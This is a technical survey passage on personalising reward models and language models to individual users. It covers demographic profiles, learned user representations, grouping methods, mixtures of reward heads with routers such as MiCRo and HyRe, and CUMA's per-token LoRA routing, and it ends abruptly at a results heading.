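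### How far demographics predict individual taste

Group averages differ. For example, white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic. But concluding that a particular white annotator will do so is the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. A router that receives only a profile has to make this kind of inference for every user.

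Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested an architecture much like a hard router over profiles. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 American annotators on whether online comments were toxic. A shared language model encoded each comment, and every annotator had a separate output layer. The researchers inserted a layer for the annotator's group, by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, between the shared model and the output layers. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups while keeping the group sizes.

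The group layers gave no statistically significant gain. For men, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that here weighs both labels equally) was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women, all three scores were between 62.2 and 62.4. But each annotator already had a personal layer trained on their own judgements, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little when the model already has a person's history. It leaves open whether they help when there is no history.

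Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output head that reward models use, on four versions of the input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater; and the text with both the demographics and the ID.

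For test raters who had also appeared in training, the attributes improved predictions, but the ID improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. For new raters, the attributes gave a negligible gain over the text alone. The researchers then compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters who shared a common one, and found nearly all of the first gain among the unique raters. The model had used the four attributes to identify individual raters and had learned little about how people of a given age or education rate texts.

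*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier's finding that demographic and similar variables explain less than 10 percent of the variance in people's labels on most subjective tasks. In the sleep example, if an attribute predicts a person's group correctly 70 percent of the time, people in its two categories choose the short answer 66 and 34 percent of the time. The attribute then explains 10 percent of the variance in choices, while one earlier choice by the same person explains 41 percent.

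In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), language models simulating survey respondents from demographics alone gave plausible but nearly interchangeable answers about retirement. Adding a real person's own survey answers restored some of the individual variation, though how much depended on the attitude being measured. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports that age, gender, education and job details were of limited use for predicting most workplace attitudes. Job satisfaction was reasonably predictable, but stress among older and senior staff was particularly individual.

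Some evidence also supports giving the router a profile. Removing the profile from the router's input lowered Sun and colleagues' accuracy on World Values Survey questions by 3.6 points. Accuracy was only about 2 points lower on profiles held out of training, so some of what the router learned carried over to new combinations of attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotator IDs made them worse.

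Subject matter probably explains much of the conflict. The values survey covers dozens of countries and asks about matters such as religion, on which countries differ widely. Both studies led by Orlikowski used American raters and mostly asked how a text comes across. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found the same divide within a single experiment. Demographics helped most on religion, politics and science but added little on sports and entertainment, where a person's earlier opinions did help. Using both was best in most categories, but in several, adding a second source made predictions worse than using one alone.

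A preference for short or detailed answers seems more like a taste in entertainment than a religious belief, though none of these studies tested this directly. A demographic profile will probably help with contested moral and political questions across countries, but very little with style. It works best as a starting estimate. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates individuals from written accounts of their values, found that demographics helped mainly when the account did not cover the question.

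### Missing, false and sensitive profiles

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable for privacy reasons. A missing profile is easier to handle, because the router can fall back on the groups' shares, provided its training data included blank profiles.

False profiles do more damage than their number suggests. Suppose users come from two countries, and a router has learned from accurate profiles that country predicts the group 70 percent of the time, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.641. If one user in five then gives the wrong country, the router is right only 62 percent of the time but is as confident as before. The loss rises to 0.683, which erases four-fifths of the gain. Retraining on the unreliable profiles would make the router less confident and lower the loss to 0.675.

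The result from Orlikowski and colleagues also raises a privacy problem. None of the four attributes identifies anyone alone, but together they singled out some raters well enough for the model to learn their individual habits. A router trained on profiles can do the same, and would then hold information about individuals that its operator believes is about groups. The operator can check for this by measuring the router's gain separately for users with rare and common profiles.

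Leaving the profile field empty may not protect a user either. Sun and colleagues list inferring demographics that the user has not given as future work, and *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) proposes a test of whether models adapt to attributes that appear only implicitly in a conversation. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used only self-reported attributes because they considered such information sensitive. That is the better rule for a router, since a user who declines to state their religion has not agreed to have the system guess it, and for most questions of style the guess would help very little.

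Histories are also personal data. *ExpertIVS* tested how well a model could reconstruct people's demographics from accounts of their values, and average accuracy ranged from 39.5 percent for Kenyans to 59.2 percent for Britons. Country was the easiest attribute to recover, and the model got it right every time for Germans.

### Learning a representation from past choices

The simplest way to use a history is to give the system some of the user's labelled pairs and let it learn what they have in common. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that turns a few of a user's choices, $D_u$, into a probability distribution over a short vector $z$. The reward model then receives $z$ along with the prompt and the answer. Training maximises

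$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the user's other choices. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder for moving far from a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, so a vector becomes specific only as far as the choices support it. The spread of $q$ indicates how uncertain the system still is about the user.

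For language models, a pretrained model encodes every prompt and answer. A small network then combines the two encoded answers in each pair, and an attention layer merges the pairs into one distribution. The researchers had to show the encoder each training example several times, with different selections of the same user's choices, to make it learn what the selections had in common.

The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities, with simulated users who each cared about one quality. With two kinds of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, a GPT-2 reward model's accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent, and a Llama 2 7B model's from 47 to 76 percent. With four kinds of user, the GPT-2 model improved only from 53 to 61 percent. The starting figures are near chance partly because the researchers removed the pairs of answers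 that all users agreed on. On ordinary data, where people agree more often, a single model would start with higher accuracy, leaving less room for improvement.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent a user as a mixture of prototypes. Each of $K$ prototypes is a point $p_k$ in a learned space of answers, and a user's ideal point is

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(u)} p_k,$$

with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The model predicts that the user prefers whichever answer lies closer to $a_u$. The weights play the same part as a router's, but training fits them separately for each user and no network computes them from an input. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights, $K-1$ free numbers. Two prototypes therefore need few comparisons, and in the experiments the number required grew with $K$. Until a new user has made any choices,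 the average of the earlier users can stand in.

The results depended heavily on whether the data contained substantial disagreement. Chen and colleagues applied one of two colour filters to each picture and simulated users who each preferred one filter. Accuracy reached 95.2 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for a single model. On real human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy for people seen in training was 59.3 percent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, whose makers gave labellers strict rules and kept only those who agreed with them. That explanation is plausible, but it means the large gains for both methods come from disagreements that researchers put into the data.

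A router can take $z$ or the fitted weights as its user input $u$. Poddar and colleagues' reward model has no separate experts, so it is also an alternative to routing.

### Assigning users to groups by likelihood

A system can also sort users into explicit groups while they are using it, and the tutoring benchmark includes two methods that do this. COLDB, an existing algorithm, links each new student to all earlier ones and cuts a link when the two students' estimated preferences differ by more than a threshold, which shrinks as choices accumulate. COLDB-LR, a variant that Puech and colleagues designed for short sessions, instead assigns a student to the group whose model best predicts the choices the student has made. Before the first choice, it uses a model fitted to all students.

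CODuel, the paper's own method, describes earlier students by a mixture of preference distributions instead of assigning each student firmly to one group. It adds a broad component for students unlike any seen so far, and it updates its estimate of the current student after each choice. It uses information from other students only while that information has been predicting choices better than learning each student's preferences separately. The table gives the scores.

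| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 mixes of traits | 350 mixes with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| COLDB | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| COLDB-LR | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |

On the eight new profiles, both grouping methods did worse than learning from each student alone. For COLDB-LR, the likely culprit is a loose setting. A student joins the best-predicting group only if that group's log-likelihood trails that of the student's own fitted model by no more than

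$$t\,\frac{d}{2}\,\big(1 + \ln(1+n)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of preference weights, $n$ the number of choices so far and $t$ a tolerance. In the tutoring test $d$ was 7, and tuning on the development students had selected $t = 2$. After 24 choices the allowance is 29.5 nats. A group model that predicted every choice at fifty-fifty would lose only 16.6 nats and would still qualify, so the rule can have turned hardly anyone away. When the researchers later tried every setting on the eight new profiles themselves, the strictest tolerance, 0.25, did best and raised the score from 22 to 34. A developer could not have made that choice in advance, but the result shows how much a grouping rule can depend on one number.

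A simulation with known preferences shows when grouping helps. Each simulated user made 20 fairly noisy choices. The entries are avoidable losses, so lower is better.

| Population | Each user alone | COLDB | COLDB-LR | CODuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distinct types | 930 | 624 | 308 | 219 |
| Eight distinct types | 927 | 1,377 | 959 | 618 |
| Tastes spread continuously | 850 | 868 | 877 | 611 |
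| Nothing in common | 865 | 1,792 | 1,283 | 867 |

With two distinct user types, assignment by likelihood removes two-thirds of the loss. With eight types, 20 noisy choices are too few, and the benefit disappears. When users have nothing in common, COLDB-LR does 48 percent worse than individual learning. With more consistent choices, it beats individual learning for eight types as well, but it still does worse when users have nothing in common.

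CODuel's advantage comes from modelling how widely tastes vary, not from finding discrete groups. Replacing its mixture with a single broad distribution raised the avoidable loss by 7 percent on the eight profiles and lowered it by about 2 percent on the other two populations. Assuming that all students were close to one type raised it by 9 to 30 percent. These results favour graded weights over firm group membership when a history is short.

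All of these students were simulated. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons as the described students would, and the language model's choices matched each researcher's slightly more often (74 and 73 percent) than the researchers' choices matched each other (70 percent). The simulation is therefore about as good as an outsider's guess at what a student wants, but nobody has yet compared it with real students' choices.

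### New users from small groups

Suppose that 10 percent of users belong to a detailed-answer group whose members pick the detailed answer with probability 0.8. The other 90 percent pick it with probability 0.3. A new user picks the detailed answer twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user belongs to the minority is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.064}{0.145} = 0.44.$$

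After one detailed pick the probability is 0.23, and after three it is 0.68. A router that sends each user to the most probable group therefore gives every minority member the majority's expert for at least their first two choices, whatever they pick. If the groups were the same size, one detailed pick would raise the probability to 0.73.

Minority members also don't pick the detailed answer every time. Only 51 percent pick it three times in a row, and one short pick among the three lowers the probability that the user is in the minority to 0.18. After three choices, the router places 97 percent of the majority and 51 percent of the minority correctly. Its overall accuracy is 93 percent, compared with 90 percent for sending everybody to the majority's expert. After ten choices, it places 88 percent of the minority correctly.

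The router's calculation is correct, because the majority is so large that most people who pick two detailed answers do belong to it. But the delay affects the same people every time, and it hurts them most on their first visits, when they are deciding whether the assistant is useful.

Better questions shorten the delay. Suppose minority users choose the detailed answer in some pair with probability 0.9, and majority users with probability 0.1. Two detailed picks then raise the probability that a user belongs to the minority to 0.90. A developer can give new users two or three such pairs as a short questionnaire. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the most informative questions and needed half as many to match the results of random ones. Puech and colleagues gained less from a similar idea, at most about 4 percent, but in their setting every answer shown to gain information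 was also part of the student's experience.

A profile can move the starting point, but this can make the router slower to recognize some members of the group. If the minority makes up 25 percent of one country's users, two detailed picks there give a probability of 0.70 that the user belongs to it. In a country where the minority makes up 5 percent, the same two picks give 0.27, and a minority member needs four in a row to pass one half. An operator can avoid this delay by letting a stated wish, such as "I prefer detailed answers", override the calculation. The few users who say so by mistake can change it back.

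## Training a router over reward heads

Most preference datasets record which answer a person chose but not what that person wanted, and comparisons with a stated wish are scarce. MiCRo (Shen et al.) trains in two stages. The first stage learns the reward heads and an initial router from large sets of anonymous comparisons. The second freezes the heads and retrains the router on a few hundred comparisons with a stated wish.

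### Learning the heads

MiCRo freezes GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter reward model, and adds $K$ linear heads and a router with one layer of 128 units and a softmax output. With ten heads, training updates only about 425,000 parameters.

The researchers deliberately included disagreement in the training data. The HelpSteer2 dataset rates answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, while RPR compares answers under stated criteria such as clarity or humour. The researchers used each quality or criterion to produce a separate set of choices between answers. They then removed the pairs where the same answer won every time, and mixed the rest without labelling which quality or criterion had decided each choice. This gave 23,500 training pairs from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The same two answers can therefore appear twice with opposite labels, much as the two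 groups in the sleep example would label them.

Write $\Delta_k = r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)$ for the lead that head $k$ gives the chosen answer. The loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k) \;-\; 0.5\,H\big(w(x)\big), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k.$$

The first term is the mixture likelihood. Each head makes its own Bradley-Terry prediction, the predictions are averaged using the router's weights, and the loss is low when the average gives the actual choice a high probability. The second term rewards spread-out weights, to keep a single head from receiving most of the weight.

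The coefficient of 0.5 makes the second term large. With ten heads, spreading the weight equally instead of putting it all on one head lowers the loss by $0.5 \ln 10 = 1.15$ nats, whereas knowing the user's group perfectly lowers it by only 0.368 nats in the sleep example. The objective therefore favours nearly equal weights, as Wang and colleagues found when they audited it.

### Mixing probabilities instead of scores

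A simpler loss would average the heads' scores first and apply the Bradley-Terry rule once, giving $-\log\sigma\big(\sum_k w_k\Delta_k\big)$. *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for sequences of actions rather than text, works this way. The two losses train the heads differently, as their gradients show. With averaged scores, a comparison pushes head $k$ towards the chosen answer with strength

$$w_k\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_j w_j\Delta_j\big)\Big),$$

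so heads with equal weights all get the same push. With mixed probabilities, the strength is

$$q_k\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_k)\big), \qquad q_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma(\Delta_j)}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that the choice came from group $k$. It plays the same role as the membership probability in expectation-maximisation, but for a single comparison instead of a user's whole history.

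Suppose somebody picks the short answer about sleep, and two equally weighted heads gave that choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging their scores gives a lead of zero and a prediction of 0.5, so training pushes both heads towards the short answer with strength 0.25. Mixing the probabilities instead attributes only a tenth of the choice to the second head, so its push is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, that push would fall to 0.01 under mixing but stay at 0.25 under averaging. With mixing, a head that has learned the detailed-answer group's preferences can therefore keep them when it trains on short-answer users' choices.

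Averaging linear heads also has no advantage over using a single head if the router gives the same weights on every prompt, because the weighted sum of $K$ linear heads is itself a linear head. With mixed probabilities, the heads can still differ in this case, but they don't have to.

Ranking many candidates or training a policy requires a score for each answer, but a mixed probability only compares two answers. Wang and colleagues therefore train with mixed probabilities and then use the weighted sum of the heads' scores as the reward, although the training loss doesn't keep those scores on a common scale.

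### Teaching the router with the Hedge update

In the second stage, the router takes a sentence of context followed by the user's prompt. In one RPR example, the user asks for a house layout in HTML and CSS, and the context is a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. For HelpSteer2, the researchers wrote one context sentence for each of the five qualities.

No label says which head suits which context, so MiCRo infers it from the choices. Let $p_k$ be the probability head $k$ gives to the choice the user actually made, and $\omega_k$ the router's current weight for that head. The new weights should minimise

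$$\sum_k w_k\,(-\log p_k) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\omega).$$

The first term moves weight to heads that predicted the choice. The second penalises departures from the current weights, with a strength $\tau$ called the temperature. The minimum has a closed form:

$$w_k = \frac{\omega_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \omega_j\, p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

This is the update used by Hedge, an online-learning algorithm that multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks as that expert's loss grows. MiCRo trains the router to predict the result from the prompt and context, and recomputes these targets at the start of each of ten passes through the data.

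Take three heads with equal weights that gave the chosen answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Temperature | Head at 0.8 | Head at 0.5 | Head at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.009 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the target is $q_k$ from the first stage. Shen and colleagues used temperatures of 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR. At 0.001, the weight of a head that gave the choice a probability of 0.51 grows by a factor of about 400 million relative to that of a head that gave it 0.50. The target is then nearly one-hot, with almost all the weight on one head, and the router's current weights hardly matter.

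The trained router can still give soft weights, because it averages over examples it can't tell apart. If 50 examples share a context and the three heads are best on 30, 15 and 5 of them, the router's loss is lowest at weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

At such a low temperature, however, the update depends on how often a head gives the highest probability, not on the margin. Suppose head A gives every choice a probability of 0.90, while head B gives 0.91 on 60 percent of examples and 0.10 on the rest. Head A alone would predict every choice correctly. But head B gives the higher probability on 60 percent of examples, so a router that can't distinguish the examples learns weights of 0.4 for head A and 0.6 for head B. On the remaining 40 percent, the mixed probability is then 0.42, and the prediction is wrong. At temperature 1, repeated updates would move all the weight to head A. A developer copying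 the method should therefore test different temperatures.

### MiCRo's results

For each quality, the router trained on 50 examples with context, for a total of 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR. The table shows average accuracy at predicting choices on held-out pairs.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| MiCRo | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 0.711 | 0.840 |
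| Best MiCRo head for each quality | 0.811 | 0.921 |

MiCRo comes close to ArmoRM on RPR and passes it on HelpSteer2 with far less supervision, since ArmoRM trained on more than 500,000 detailed ratings. The last row estimates how much a perfect choice of head could add. A deployed system could not obtain this result, because the researchers picked the right head for each quality by looking at the test scores. MiCRo's router achieved 62 percent of the possible gain over a single head on RPR and 41 percent on HelpSteer2.

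Much of the 16-point gain on RPR comes from a weak baseline. The single head was trained on RPR's conflicting labels and came to favour creative answers. It scored 0.88 on humour but 0.33 on scientific rigour and 0.42 on factual accuracy. Single heads trained on other data did much better on the same test, scoring 0.775 after HelpSteer2 and 0.800 after preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons. MiCRo's 0.822 is about 2 points higher than the best of these.

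Results were similar in the transfer tests, where the researchers trained MiCRo on one dataset and tested it on RPR. When trained on preference-700K, MiCRo scored 0.811, compared with 0.800 for a single head. When it was trained on HelpSteer2, the paper reports an average of 0.813, but the nine individual scores average 0.804. A single head scored 0.775.

Comparing MiCRo with a fixed-weight mixture would show what the router contributes. Shen and colleagues report 0.784 on RPR for such a static mixture, but its nine scores are identical to those they report for a static mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. When they repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the static mixture scored 0.606 on RPR, the single head 0.622 and MiCRo 0.844. On HelpSteer2, the 8-billion-parameter MiCRo led the single head by less than a point.

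Routing also lowered accuracy on some qualities. On RPR, accuracy for storytelling fell from 0.84 with a single head to 0.75 with MiCRo, and for creativity from 0.68 to 0.63, although MiCRo had heads that scored 0.88 on storytelling and 0.90 on creativity. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of context examples. Tripling that number raised the two scores only to 0.80 and 0.67, so there is probably another cause as well, possibly the low temperature.

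All these scores depend on a context that states explicitly what the user wants. On HelpSteer2, the router only has to recognise which of five fixed sentences precedes the prompt. Shen and colleagues note that the contexts are partly synthetic and that real users often leave their intent implicit.

### Adapting the router to a new preference

A new preference may be known only from a few labelled choices, with no description. Wang and colleagues tested whether updating the router alone is enough in that case. They trained 20 heads on preference-700K and froze them. They then adapted the router for seven RPR criteria, using 50 labelled examples and the Hedge update at a temperature of 0.001. The mixtures they compared differed only in training objective. One used extra loss terms that make heads specialise, and the others used the ordinary mixture loss or MiCRo's objective.

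Accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10 percent with specialised heads, compared with 9.57 points with ordinary heads and 9.35 with MiCRo's, both to about 53 percent. Ordinary heads score answers so similarly that no set of weights changes the result much. The specialised heads gained about 14 points with only five examples, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 examples.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a different reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, and with heads trained on LMArena, a dataset of votes comparing chatbots' answers. The table gives accuracy after adaptation, with the gain in brackets. It includes HyRe, which reweights heads without a router.

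| Heads | 3B model, preference-700K | 8B model, preference-700K | 3B model, LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 72.1 (+25.8) | 80.2 (+36.1) | 79.2 (+21.8) |
| Ordinary mixture | 53.5 (+9.6) | 65.9 (+21.5) | 78.7 (+16.4) |
| MiCRo objective | 53.3 (+9.4) | 46.7 (+2.9) | 76.4 (+15.2) |
| HyRe | 49.5 (+6.0) | 47.9 (+3.7) | 80.0 (+17.0) |

Specialised heads are clearly the best in the first two columns. In the LMArena run they still have the largest gain, but only because they start lower, at 57.4 percent compared with 63.0 for HyRe. HyRe ends slightly ahead, and ordinary heads finish within half a point of the specialised ones. Switching the training data from preference-700K to LMArena raised the final accuracy of the ordinary heads by 25 points, more than specialisation added in any of the three runs. A developer whose heads adapt badly therefore has reason to try other training data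 as well as another loss.

The audit's figures can't be compared with those in the MiCRo paper. ArmoRM scores 84.0 percent on RPR in the MiCRo paper but 42.87 percent in the audit. Its scores for scientific rigour and factual accuracy differ by less than 10 points between the two papers, but its humour score falls from 95 percent in the MiCRo paper to 14 percent in the audit. This pattern would make sense if only the MiCRo paper's test included the stated criterion in the prompt.

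RPR's criteria also conflict more sharply than most users' preferences do. For a test closer to individual people, Wang and colleagues used PersonalLLM, which simulates each user as a weighted combination of ten reward models. They adapted each method to five such users, with 50 examples per user. Adaptation raised the accuracy of specialised heads by 2.47 points to 94.10 percent and that of HyRe by 0.17 to 93.70, but it lowered the ordinary mixture's by 0.74 and MiCRo's by 0.90. A single head scored 92.40 percent without adaptation, because each test pair compared a user's highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one and the users mostly agreed. With 1,000 test pairs, the 0.4-point difference between specialised heads and HyRe is within sampling error. The losses show that retraining a router on a few choices can make it serve a user worse.

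Better prediction of choices is valuable only if it leads to better answers. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models against adapted reward models, one for creativity and one for scientific rigour. A language model judged their answers against those of a model trained on the unadapted reward. The models trained on adapted rewards won 53.0 percent of comparisons and lost 45.5 percent on creativity, and won 52.0 percent and lost 44.5 percent on rigour. Each test used 200 prompts, so both leads were 15 answers, about one standard deviation from zero if the models were equally good.

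The router's weights also roughly show what an adaptation changed. After adaptation to factual accuracy, the head that gained the most weight was one that mainly handled requests to summarise or extract information. For innovativeness, it was a head for questions with an absurd premise. But a weight shows how much a head is used, not which answers it favours. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), measures a head's contribution to a decision as its weight times the difference between its scores for the two answers. A head with a weight of 0.6 that scores the answers 0.1 apart contributes 0.06, while a head with a weight of 0.2 that scores them 3 points apart contributes 0.6.

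### Reweighting heads without reading the prompt

If a user has already made some choices, a system can use them to compute that user's weights over the reward heads, without a trained router. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with HyRe, a method that uses 100 small heads on one shared reward model. All the heads train on the same data. To keep them from becoming identical, each head adds the output of its own fixed, randomly initialised network to its prediction. The heads increase the size of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.03 percent.

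For a new user, HyRe adds up each head's loss $\ell$ over the user's labelled examples and sets

$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_{k,i}\Big).$$

HyRe's formula resembles MiCRo's Hedge update, but it sums over examples before taking the exponential. MiCRo's update finds the best head for each example separately, and the router then averages the results, whereas HyRe scores each head on all of the user's examples together. A head that comes a close second on every example can therefore still get the largest weight in HyRe. The same weights apply to every prompt, so a user who wants short answers about sleep and long ones about tax law gets the same compromise for both.

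HyRe's loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 before rescaling, so three heads with no, one and two mistakes get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so if a user clicks the wrong button on a pair where a good head was 99 percent sure, the error divides that head's weight by 100. On a test set about questions an assistant should decline, five examples raised accuracy from 58.6 to 69.1 percent with HyRe's loss and to 62.6 percent with the logarithmic loss.

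Lee and colleagues also varied the temperature. At a temperature of 1, going from one example to 20 raised average accuracy by 1.0 points. At 0.01, nearly all the weight went to a single head, and the extra examples raised accuracy by 0.02 points. Very high temperatures left the weights almost equal and reduced the gain.

Reweighting can only combine the scores the heads already give. The weights are never negative, so if every head scores the short answer higher than the plan, no weighting will favour the plan. Lee and colleagues tried reweighting one set of heads to favour either helpful or harmless answers. Reweighting for harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9 to 57.7 percent, while fine-tuning the whole reward model for it reached 73.3 percent.

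HyRe's reweighting works much better with MiCRo's heads than with its own. Shen and colleagues applied it to MiCRo's heads, using 16 labelled examples per quality from the test data, and scored 0.897 on RPR. HyRe's own heads scored 0.682 with the same number of labels, and MiCRo's router scored 0.822 without any. At least with these heads, a few choices that reflect a preference are thus more useful than a description of it. The router's advantage is that it can serve someone who has made no choices yet.

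*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions, which correspond to heads. The method fits the weights to each user by gradient descent from a learned starting point. For each training user, it takes one gradient step from the common starting weights on a small part of that user's choices, then tests the adjusted weights on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the base functions so that the next such step works better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this update.

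For example, suppose two base functions start with weights of 0.5 each. The first scores the user's chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and the second scores it 2 points lower, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is 50 percent. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which raises the probability to 60 percent.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices. On PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries, it was 65.3 percent accurate, compared with 64.4 percent for one model shared by all users. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 69.6 and 67.8 percent. Part of each gain comes from a newer underlying reward model that the shared model did not use. With the older one, the method scored 64.9 and 68.8 percent, gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points over the shared model. The learned starting point mattered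 most. Without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1 percent, below the shared model. Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable improvement.

*MoF* (2026) reintroduces a router but bases its routing on the user's history instead of the prompt. A single linear layer scores the shared heads for each user, and top-k routing selects among them. New users need no separate fitting because the router computes their weights in one pass.

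The latest evidence casts doubt on whether any per-user weighting helps with real people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The study used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of real choices, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and personal weights did not beat the shared weights even with 50 comparisons. The shared part did help, raising accuracy 3 points above that of the original reward model.

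The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. On simulated users with planted preferences, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. When Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's real answers, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with the same amount of data per person. The method could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the frozen reward model doesn't represent. The researchers also reran LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user a weighted blend of shared reward functions. LoRe scored 3 points below the original reward model, which was worse than its published results. Its developers told the researchers that a preprocessing bug had affected the published figures.

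## Training a router over LoRA adapters or whole policies

When the experts are adapters or whole policies instead of reward heads, developers can train them directly on the answers people chose. These systems differ most in whether the router selects experts at every token, once per request or once per user.

### Routing each token by content and profile

CUMA, Sun and colleagues' system for users from different cultures, makes a routing choice at every token. It turns the user's profile into a sentence, such as a description of a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand. A small frozen language model then converts the sentence into a vector $e_d$ of 1,024 numbers. Similar descriptions get similar vectors, which helps the router with combinations of attributes absent from training.

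The router joins this vector to the model's internal state $h$ at the current token and computes a score for each of eight LoRA adapters, $s = W_r[h; e_d]$. Only the two highest-scoring adapters are active, and a softmax over their scores gives their weights. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In every layer, the adapters modify the query and value matrices, which control how the model draws on earlier text. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, stays frozen.

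With a single matrix $W_r$, each expert's score is the sum of a part that depends on the text and a part that depends on the profile. Within a layer, the profile therefore adds the same amount to a given expert's score at every token. If the profile part puts expert A 1 point ahead of expert B, B scores higher only when its text part exceeds A's by more than 1 point. The paper's appendix instead describes a router with a hidden layer of 256 units, where the profile's effect can vary with the text. A user's religion could then matter for a question about marriage but not for one about sleep.

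The reported parameter counts fit the appendix's version if the query and value matrices in each of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers have their own router, for 72 routers in all. The routers would then have about 95 million parameters, three times as many as eight rank-8 adapters combined.

### Training on answers, then on preferences

Sun and colleagues train the adapters and the router together, in two stages. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the answer that a person with the given profile chose. The loss covers only the letter of the chosen option for survey questions, and the whole text of the preferred answer for conversations.

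The second stage applies only to conversations and uses either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. DPO compares a chosen and a rejected answer under the same profile. When a user picked one answer out of four, this gives three pairs.

With GRPO, the model writes eight answers to the same prompt and profile. GPT-4o compares each one with the base model's answer and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training then uses each answer's advantage over its group,

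$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If six answers win and two lose, the winners get 0.58 and the losers −1.73. If all eight win, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

Neither stage uses labels for which expert suits which user. The router's weights multiply the adapters' outputs, so the loss on the text also produces a gradient for the router, which raises the weight of an active adapter that made the correct words more likely. An adapter outside the top two for a token doesn't affect the output there and receives no gradient from it. An additional load-balancing loss discourages the router from underusing some experts.

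### CUMA's results

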